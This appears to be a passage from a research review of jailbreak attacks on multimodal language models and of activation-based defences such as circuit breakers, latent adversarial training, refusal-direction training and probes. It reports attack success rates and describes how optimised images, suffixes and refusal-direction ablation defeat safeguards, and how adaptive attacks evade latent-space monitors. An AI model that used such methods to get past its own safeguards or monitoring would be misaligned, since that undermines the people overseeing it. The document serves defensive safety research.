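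Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a disturbance to the representation than like an ordinary input, because each model's projector translates images differently. They found that the projector's output vectors were dissimilar in every pair of models they compared. In models with the same language backbone, the representations became similar again by the final layer. Disturbances introduced after the projector did transfer between models, which also suggests that the models diverge at the projector. The mathematical argument is simplified, since real networks differ by more than a rotation, and the experiments covered only models with attached encoders.

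The same reasoning explains why directions failed to transfer between models in the audit. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have activations of 5,120 numbers, so the team could compute the harmless-image shift in one and subtract it in the other. The similarity between the two models' directions was only 0.007 to 0.038. At layer 10 of Pixtral, subtracting Pixtral's own direction raised the refusal rate from 0.30 to 0.90, while subtracting LLaVA's lowered it to 0.15. Each test used only 20 prompts, but the failure is unsurprising because there is no reason to expect the 900th number in one model's activations to represent the same thing as the 900th in another's.

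Newer attacks show that optimised images can transfer between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports images that work on several models after optimisation against only one. In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues), an image made against one model had a success rate of 44.3% across nine others. The failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 therefore reflect the attacks and models they tested rather than a general limit, a possibility they had left open.

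Evidence about whether image attacks transfer between models can't settle whether text and image attacks share a mechanism inside one model. Two models might each have their own single direction that controls refusal for both text and images. An optimised image might suppress that direction in the first model but fail in the second, because the second model's projector maps the image differently. The attack wouldn't transfer, even though text and images share a mechanism in both models. An image could also work on many models because their vision encoders are similar, yet change features that no text attack changes.

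Schaeffer and colleagues left the separate question of mechanisms to future work, asking whether image and text attacks "exploit the same circuits". In 2026, *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* still listed whether all modalities share a refusal direction as an open question.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would use one model that accepts text, images and speech, such as Qwen2.5-Omni. All three inputs pass through the same language backbone, so their activations have the same axes and directions from different modalities can be compared.

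The researchers would start with several hundred harmful requests that the model refuses whether they are typed, shown as text in an image, or spoken in a neutral voice. They would pair each one with a harmless request that has similar wording. The requests would need to be the same in every modality, because otherwise a difference between text and image attacks might only reflect a difference in topic.

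They would then apply at least two existing attack families in each modality and keep the requests for which attacks succeeded in all three. People would have to read a sample of the full answers, because the phrase count and the judge disagreed badly in the audit. Failed attempts would be useful too, because a change that appears equally in failed and successful attacks is unlikely to be what makes an attack work.

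Each attack would need its own control. A text attack could be compared with the same request plus ordinary filler of equal length, and a speech attack with the same words in a neutral voice. Image attacks need two controls, one with no image and one with a harmless image. In the audit, a harmless image causes most of the same shift as a jailbreak image, so using it as the only control would hide most of what the attack does. Using only the no-image control would mix the attack's effect with the general effect of adding an image.

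Next, the researchers would fit a refusal direction separately on plain typed, pictured and spoken requests. They would also fit a harmfulness direction wherever the model gave enough examples. They would then compute the average shift that successful attacks cause in each modality, using different requests for each so that the shifts don't all subtract the same activations.

The main test would try every direction on every attack. Let a be the activation during the attack, c the activation for its control, and d̂ a direction scaled to length 1. The intervention is

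a′ = a + [(c − a) · d̂] d̂

This returns the activation to its control value along d̂ and leaves everything else that the attack changed. Unlike a step of fixed length, it can't push the model further towards refusal than the control did. The researchers could then calculate how much of the lost refusal comes back:

R = (refusal after restoring − refusal under attack) / (refusal of the control − refusal under attack)

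Suppose the model refuses 90% of the control requests but only 10% of the same requests under an image attack, a drop of 80 points. If restoring the image direction raises refusal to 70%, it recovers 60 of those points, so R is 0.75. If restoring the text direction raises refusal to 62%, R is 0.65, which is 87% of the value for the image direction. That would be strong evidence that the image attack works largely by suppressing a feature shared with text. If restoring the text direction raised refusal only to 18%, R would be 0.10, and most of the attack's effect would have to come from something else.

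For the random control, the researchers would take a step of the same length along a random direction. They should draw that direction from the normal variation in activations between prompts, so that the comparison isn't too easy. They should also apply the procedure to the harmless requests, to check that it doesn't simply make the model refuse more.

Three modalities give nine combinations of direction and attack. If all three directions restored refusal under all three kinds of attack, the attacks would share at least the last step before refusal. If each direction worked only on attacks in its own modality, the attacks would suppress different features. The result would be harder to interpret if one modality's direction worked better on another modality's attacks than the reverse. Foo and Lee found a similar imbalance using plain requests rather than attacks, with their text direction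 working better on speech than their speech direction did on text.

The harmfulness directions would help show where the attacks diverge. If restoring the harmfulness signal brought refusal back under the image attack but not the text attack, the image attack would probably work by suppressing that signal and the text attack by blocking refusal. This could be true even if both attacks ended up lowering the same refusal signal.

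If refusal did not return, the result would be ambiguous, because the attack might also have suppressed a second refusal direction. The researchers could check this by replacing the whole activation with the control's, which gives an upper limit on what any direction could recover at that layer and token. If the full replacement also failed, the attack would have to be working through other tokens or after the model had started its answer. Repeating the test at several layers and at all the template tokens would narrow down where the attack acts.

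The experiment would need more prompts than most existing studies used. With 63 prompts, the audit's main estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. About 400 prompts would reduce it to 5 points, small enough to tell whether a text direction works nearly as well as an image direction or only half as well.

A result from Qwen2.5-Omni might not hold for models trained on mixed-modality tokens from the start. The researchers would have to repeat the test on at least one such model. That model would need to refuse enough plain requests in each modality for them to fit the directions.

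## Do defences that train internal activations protect every modality?

Retraining a model's internal activations can protect it against image attacks as well as text attacks, but few studies have tested whether training on text alone is enough. The best evidence is that circuit breakers, which scramble the activations a model has when it produces harmful text, sharply reduced the success of image attacks on two models with very different designs. For one of those models, the circuit-breaker training used only text, and the researchers couldn't find a refusal direction from image inputs. A defence may therefore work in several modalities even if the attacks don't all suppress the same refusal feature.

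### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, usually in the first words of its answer. If an attack gets past that point, the model can often still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make the harmful answer itself hard to produce. (They are a different team from the one that developed ShiftDC.)

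The method starts with two copies of a model, one frozen as a reference and the other with small trainable additions to its weights. The training data consist of a circuit breaker set, which contains harmful text, and a retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

At each training step, both copies process a batch of harmful text, x. Let h(x) be the activation in the frozen copy at a chosen layer, and h′(x) the activation in the copy being trained. The rerouting loss is

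L_s = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

where cos is the cosine similarity. Training reduces this loss by turning the new activation away from the original one. The loss reaches 0 when the two are at right angles, and turning the activation further brings no benefit.

Both copies also process a batch of ordinary text, u. The retention loss is the distance between their activations:

L_r = ‖h(u) − h′(u)‖

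This keeps the trained copy close to the original on ordinary text. The total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and the two weights change during training. At step t of T, they are

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

where α is a constant. Nearly all the weight is on rerouting at first, and the two losses have equal weight by the last step.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and a harmful sentence produces (3, 4) in the frozen copy. Before training, the other copy produces the same activation, so the rerouting loss is 1. If training moves that activation to (4, 3), the loss is still 0.96, but at (4, −3) it is 0. Later layers learned to continue harmful text from activations like (3, 4), so they can't use (4, −3). If an ordinary sentence's activation moves from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the retention loss is 1, which pulls the activation back toward (1, 2).

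When an attack gets past refusal in a model trained this way, the model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

Models that already refuse reliably pose a problem for the training, because a harmful request produces the activations of a refusal rather than those of a harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contained the harmful answers without the requests. They also put refusals in the retain set so that the model would continue to refuse. The average attack success rate across six tests was 2.5% with the added examples and 5.8% without them.

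Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. Scores on general tests barely changed. The main drawback was that Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of a sample of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

One of the nine attacks directly changed the model's activations along a direction associated with refusal, which the team recalculated for each model. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 8.7% with circuit breakers. The defence can therefore work when an attacker has disturbed the refusal signal, so it does not depend entirely on that signal.

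How well circuit breakers work depends on the harmful text in their training data. Circuit breakers trained on a single category of harm worked best on that category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected better against other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

### Testing circuit breakers on images

Zou and colleagues also tested the method on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a language model with an attached image encoder. They used 133 harmful behaviours, each pairing an image with a request that refers to it. People labelled whether the model complied. The table shows compliance rates with the original images and with optimised ones, and the model's scores on two tests of ordinary ability.

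| | Original model | With a safety instruction | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, original images | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Compliance, optimised images | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| MMMU | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-Wild (conversation about images) | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

With optimised images, the model complied with 121 of the 133 requests before training and 19 afterwards. The safety instruction worked fairly well on the original images but didn't help once the images were optimised. With circuit breakers, the model complied with none of the requests about hate speech or malware, but with 22.9% of those about illegal activity.

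The team trained only the language backbone and froze the image encoder and projector. The optimised images could still disturb the vectors that reached the backbone, so the protection must come from how the backbone processed them.

This experiment doesn't test transfer from text, because the training alternated between text and multimodal examples. To make the multimodal ones, the team had a language model write harmful requests and answers to go with ordinary photographs. They don't report a version trained on text alone, so it isn't clear how much the photographs contributed.

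*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* tests circuit breakers trained on text alone. The researchers applied them to Chameleon-7B, which learned from mixed text and image tokens from the start, then attacked the model with both text and images on 80 harmful requests.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Success before circuit breakers | Success with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
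| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Optimised images, first type | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Optimised images, second type | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Optimised text suffixes | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| One image reused for all requests | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Removing a refusal direction found in text | 81.3% | 5.0% |

The fifth row shows the result for the reused image that worked best against the defended model. For the optimised images and suffixes in the second to fourth rows, the researchers made new attacks against the defended model, so the drop can't be explained only by old attacks failing on new weights. The text-trained defence appears to have worked at least as well on images as on text, though the gap between 3.8% and 10.0% is only five answers out of 80.

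Under the first type of image attack, the model refused 66.2% of requests with circuit breakers, up from 13.8% without them. Since the attack's success rate was low, about a third of the model's responses were neither harmful nor refusals, and many of these were probably nonsense. The researchers didn't count an answer from the defended model as harmful if it contained more than 15 special characters. This is a sensible way to exclude nonsense, but it might also exclude some harmful answers that contain computer code.

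### What the two image tests imply

In Chameleon, removing a refusal direction found using text inputs made the undefended model comply with most harmful requests, but the same method found no refusal direction using image inputs. If the model really has no such direction for images, text-trained circuit breakers must have stopped the image attacks in some other way.

The failed search is weak evidence that the direction doesn't exist. The paper mentions it only in a footnote, without details. It also notes that Chameleon often refuses harmless requests. If the model refused many of the harmless prompts in the search, subtracting their mean activation would have removed much of the refusal signal.

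Even so, there is a simpler reason to expect circuit breakers to transfer. Whether an attack uses an image or a suffix, the same backbone generates the harmful answer as text. The training targets the activations involved in generating that text, regardless of which feature the attack suppressed to get the model to start.

This explanation is slightly too simple. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the text of requests as well as answers, so their defence could also act before the answer begins. Something similar may have happened in Chameleon, where refusals became much more common under attack.

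Neither experiment shows whether text-trained circuit breakers work when the image conveys the harm. In the Chameleon study, every harmful request was complete without its image, so both the request and the answer resembled the training data. The requests to LLaVA-NeXT did refer to their images, but that model had multimodal training.

The success of one defence against text and image attacks is therefore poor evidence that the attacks suppress the same refusal feature. Neither study measured how far its image attacks moved activations along a refusal direction.

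### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training also changes the model's weights, but it aims to keep the model refusing while something disturbs its internal ("latent") activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed the version most relevant to jailbreaks.

Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. Split the model into two parts, so that f turns the request into activations at some layer and g turns those activations into an answer. Let L be the loss for an answer, which is low when the model is likely to give it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective compactly:

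min over θ, max over δ, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ is a disturbance whose length can't exceed a fixed limit.

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the δ that makes the safe answer least likely and the harmful answer most likely. That paper's implementation updates δ 16 times for each batch. The outer step keeps δ fixed and changes the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer. Sheshadri's team perturbed activations only at the request's tokens, in four layers spread through the model, and also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

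A simplified example shows what the model can learn from this. Suppose it refuses whenever w · h is positive, where h is the activation and w is a set of weights of length 1. A disturbance of length 3 can lower w · h by at most 3. If h is (2, 5) and w is (1, 0), the score is 2, and the worst disturbance reduces it to −1, so the model complies. If training changes w to (0.6, 0.8), the score is 5.2, and the worst disturbance reduces it to 2.2, so the model still refuses. The score is higher because the model now uses both numbers in h instead of only the first.

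Sheshadri and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B with two versions, one given ordinary refusal training and the other also trained against disturbances. Refusal training alone reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the disturbances reduced it to 0.9%. For an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while adding the disturbances lowered it to 3.3%.

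The disturbances also affected the embeddings of the request's tokens, so changes to deeper layers may not explain the whole improvement. The team still found ways to jailbreak the defended model by hand.

Training against disturbances took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and a method that generates new text attacks throughout training took 6,558 times as much as refusal training. The defended Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

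This approach is attractive for multimodal models because, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), it can expose weaknesses without examples of the inputs that trigger them. Images and sounds also reach the later layers as changes in activations, so the training might prepare a model for changes that no text prompt would cause.

But the training only covers disturbances up to a certain size, and Sheshadri's team applied them to typed requests. An image can cause a larger disturbance, and it adds hundreds of tokens that can influence how the model processes later ones. The team's jailbreak tests used only text, so we don't know how well the protection extends to images or speech.

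### Removing the refusal direction during training

The inner search takes a lot of compute. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a disturbance they could calculate directly, the removal of the refusal direction.

They first checked whether text jailbreaks depend on the refusal direction. They took successful attacks of four kinds, including optimised suffixes, repeated rewriting and hand-written prompts, on three models. While each model processed an attack, they reset the activation along that direction to its average for the original harmful requests. They report that this "effectively disables all attacks" without making the models' writing worse.

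That result comes close to a mediation test for text jailbreaks. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on image or speech attacks using a direction derived from text.

However, the restored direction may represent harm as well as refusal. Yu's team measured it at the end of the user's turn, not at the end of the whole prompt, and they describe it as a predictor of harmfulness.

This could help explain why two findings about the rewriting attack seem to conflict. Chua and colleagues found that the attack left the refusal signal high in Llama-3.1-8B, while Yu's team found that it moved activations away from their refusal direction. The findings could both be right if the direction Yu's team used partly measures harmfulness.

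To train the model, they removed the refusal direction at every layer on a random share p of harmful requests and left the rest undisturbed. The loss has three parts:

L = −p · E[log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)]
  − (1 − p) · E[log P(refusal | harmful request)]
  − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

E is the average over the training examples. The first term trains the model to refuse when its most obvious sign of harm is missing. The second preserves its normal refusals, and the third discourages it from refusing everything. Because training changes the activations, the team recalculated the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

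They also argue that removing this direction is close to the worst possible disturbance. They ranked it against 99 random vectors by how much each made the model favour harmful answers, and directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has little effect on refusal, and a search like the one in latent adversarial training might find a much worse disturbance.

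The table compares versions of Llama-3-8B. It gives "forward passes" and "backward passes", the two main kinds of computation in training, relative to ordinary refusal training.

| | Original | Refusal training | Latent adversarial training | Refusal direction removed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of optimised suffixes | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Success of repeated rewriting | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
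| Success after removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.2% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 65.9% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Forward / backward passes | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 11 | 1.5 / 1 |

Latent adversarial training did better against suffix attacks, and removing the refusal direction did better against attacks that rewrite the prompt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yu and colleagues used a latent-adversarial model that another team had trained, rather than training one on their own data.

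Removing the refusal direction from the finished models produced the largest difference. The model with latent adversarial training still gave harmful answers 45.0% of the time, so training against disturbances of limited size doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on one direction. The other method's rate was only 10.4%, which is less surprising because it trained the model on exactly this disturbance.

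The same method also lowered the success rate of optimised suffixes from 63.5% to 16.6% in Mistral-7B and from 61.4% to 11.6% in Gemma-7B.

Suffixes sometimes still worked when they made the model answer in Italian or in slang. The team suggests that the refusal direction came from prompts that were too uniform in language and style, and recommends a more varied set. This limit could matter for images and speech, which differ from those prompts even more than an Italian sentence does. The published tests of this method use only text.

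### Tests on speech and images since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, under those names, on image or audio attacks. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Rebellion*, where they trained Qwen2-Audio to reason about safety before answering, using a step very similar to latent adversarial training.

The model first received ordinary training on examples of safe reasoning. It then refused all the plain harmful recordings, but gave harmful answers to 50.6% of reworded requests and 26.3% of recordings with optimised noise. The noise changed the model's activations only slightly, but that was enough to switch most of its opening words from a refusal to "Sure".

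The defence uses a single calculation, rather than a repeated search, to look for the disturbance of limited size that most increases the loss on the safety examples. It then trains the model to reason safely despite that disturbance. The rate of harmful answers fell from 50.6% to 0% on reworded requests and from 26.3% to 1.3% on recordings with noise. The model's accuracy stayed at 36.3% on mathematics problems and rose from 43.6% to 46.1% on biology questions.

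The team made new noise for each model, so the attacks on the defended model were designed for it. Longer noise was more effective. With 12 seconds of it, the defended model gave harmful answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

Under the longest noise, 65% of the defended model's answers began with "Sure", about twice the share that were harmful. In the published example, the model agrees to help, then starts reasoning again and refuses. Measuring only at the first word would therefore have missed much of the protection. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the reasoning text can contribute to a refusal.

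When the limit on disturbance size was ten times larger, optimised noise succeeded 28.8% of the time, slightly more often than without the defence, and accuracy on biology questions fell to 38.7%.

These results show that training against disturbed activations can protect a speech model, but they don't show whether protection learned from text carries over to speech, because the team appears to have converted the training questions to speech too.

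A defence could also stop a disturbance before it reaches the language backbone. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik and Naseer (2026) trained multimodal models around image encoders that resist small changes to a picture. Under strong attacks, these models were 11.7% more accurate on questions about images than models with such encoders added in simpler ways. Randomly changing each picture at the time of use also made ordinary models much more resistant.

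This approach changes the image encoder, whereas circuit breakers left the encoder alone and changed the backbone. It suits defence against attacks that hide a perturbation in the pixels. It offers no obvious protection when the picture spells out a harmful request, because an encoder that works well should pass that request on. It also does nothing for text or speech.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

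Probes can also flag harmful requests or answers from the model's activations, without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues compared probes with circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, using the same training data and allowing about the same rate of mistaken refusals. The average success rate across plain requests and four kinds of text attack was 32.6% with no defence, 6.8% with their better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers.

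Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, extended probes to images and speech. They chose the layer at which matching inputs in two modalities were most alike. For a given layer, their score is

U = average cos(matching pairs) − average cos(non-matching pairs)

A matching pair could be a picture and its caption, or a recording and its transcript. Subtracting the second average removes the similarity that all inputs share. The score was highest at layer 22 of 28 in the image model Molmo-7B and layer 21 of 32 in the speech model LLaMA-Omni 8B. This supports the idea that models represent different modalities more similarly in their later layers.

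The probe detected an average of 95.4% of harmful inputs across six tests that combined images and text, compared with 88.7% for the best alternative. On nine sets of spoken requests, its accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 98.9%. It detected only 0.4% of requests that were encoded in base64 and shown as pictures. Verma's team acknowledges that the probe can only use information that the model has extracted from the input.

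Despite the shared layers, they trained a separate probe for each modality, one on image examples and the other on spoken examples. They don't report using a probe trained on text to detect harmful images or speech, which would directly test for a shared representation of harm. The image probe learned from 3,024 harmful examples but only 517 harmless ones, all from a single collection, so it may partly recognise the style of that collection. The main image results don't include how often the probe flags harmless pictures.

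Google uses activation probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system acts on a probe's score if it is clearly high or low, and otherwise has a language model judge the request. Consulting the language model in about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than using the probe alone, although the margins of error were wide.

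The main tests of deployed activation probes cover long prompts, conversations with several turns and known jailbreaks. There seem to be no published tests of these probes on images or audio.

One of their findings suggests such tests are needed. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over many tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead worked better. Images could cause a similar problem, because a picture usually adds many more vectors to a request than a typed sentence does.

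### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to all these methods is that attackers can often defeat activation-based defences by optimising against them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) showed this for probes, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training.

The good results against image and speech attacks don't resolve this objection. The attacks on Chameleon and Qwen2-Audio targeted the defended models, but they were designed to make the models comply, not to keep their activations looking harmless. Zou and colleagues also warn that they tested their probes only against attackers who didn't know about the probes.

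In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, image attacks on the undefended model needed about a third as much computation as text suffixes and succeeded slightly more often. A defence that mainly increases the computation attacks need could therefore offer less protection when the model accepts images.

An activation-based defence can still be useful as one of several. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They recommend probes because they take little compute and work well alongside a language model that judges requests, and they suggest adding measures that act on users' accounts.

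A separate guard model doesn't rely on the main model's activations, so an attacker has to defeat it as well. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard that handles text, images, video and audio. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.4% on average at detecting harmful prompts but only 72.9% at detecting harmful answers. Using a guard requires running a second model, whereas a probe reuses activations the main model has already computed.

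Developers can also keep a model's activations private, as long as they don't release its weights. This should make it harder for attackers to optimise against a defence.

### What do the modalities need to share?

Some of these defences depend much more than others on a shared refusal feature. Steering with a text refusal direction requires that direction to cause refusal whatever the input. Training with the direction removed prepares the model for attacks that suppress it, so this defence relies on the stronger assumption that jailbreaks in every modality suppress that direction.

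Suppose a text attack suppresses one refusal feature and an image attack suppresses another. Training a model with the first feature removed may teach it to rely more on the second, which is the one the image attack suppresses. The model might still refuse the image attack because the first feature is intact, but the training doesn't ensure this.

Latent adversarial training doesn't assume a particular direction. It could protect against both attacks if each shifts activations by less than the limit used in training and in ways that training covered. But the shifts from images or speech may be larger, or may act through tokens whose activations were never disturbed in training.

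Probes for harmful requests work across modalities only if text, images and audio share a representation of harm. They could therefore catch image attacks that only block refusal, but would probably miss attacks that stop the model from recognising the harm.

Circuit breakers depend on harmful answers producing similar activations, whichever input led to them. In the example with two refusal features, it doesn't matter which one the attack suppressed, as long as the model then writes the same kind of harmful text. Results in other languages offer some support for this. In Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of harmful requests in six languages from 19.3% to 3.5%. In Mistral-7B, the rate for Thai fell only from 31.2% to 12.8%, so the protection doesn't extend equally to every language.

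That similarity is most plausible when the answer is text. Models such as Chameleon can also generate images, and producing a harmful picture might involve very different activations from writing a harmful paragraph. The tests of circuit breakers with images covered only written answers, so they don't show whether training on text would stop a model from producing harmful images or speech.
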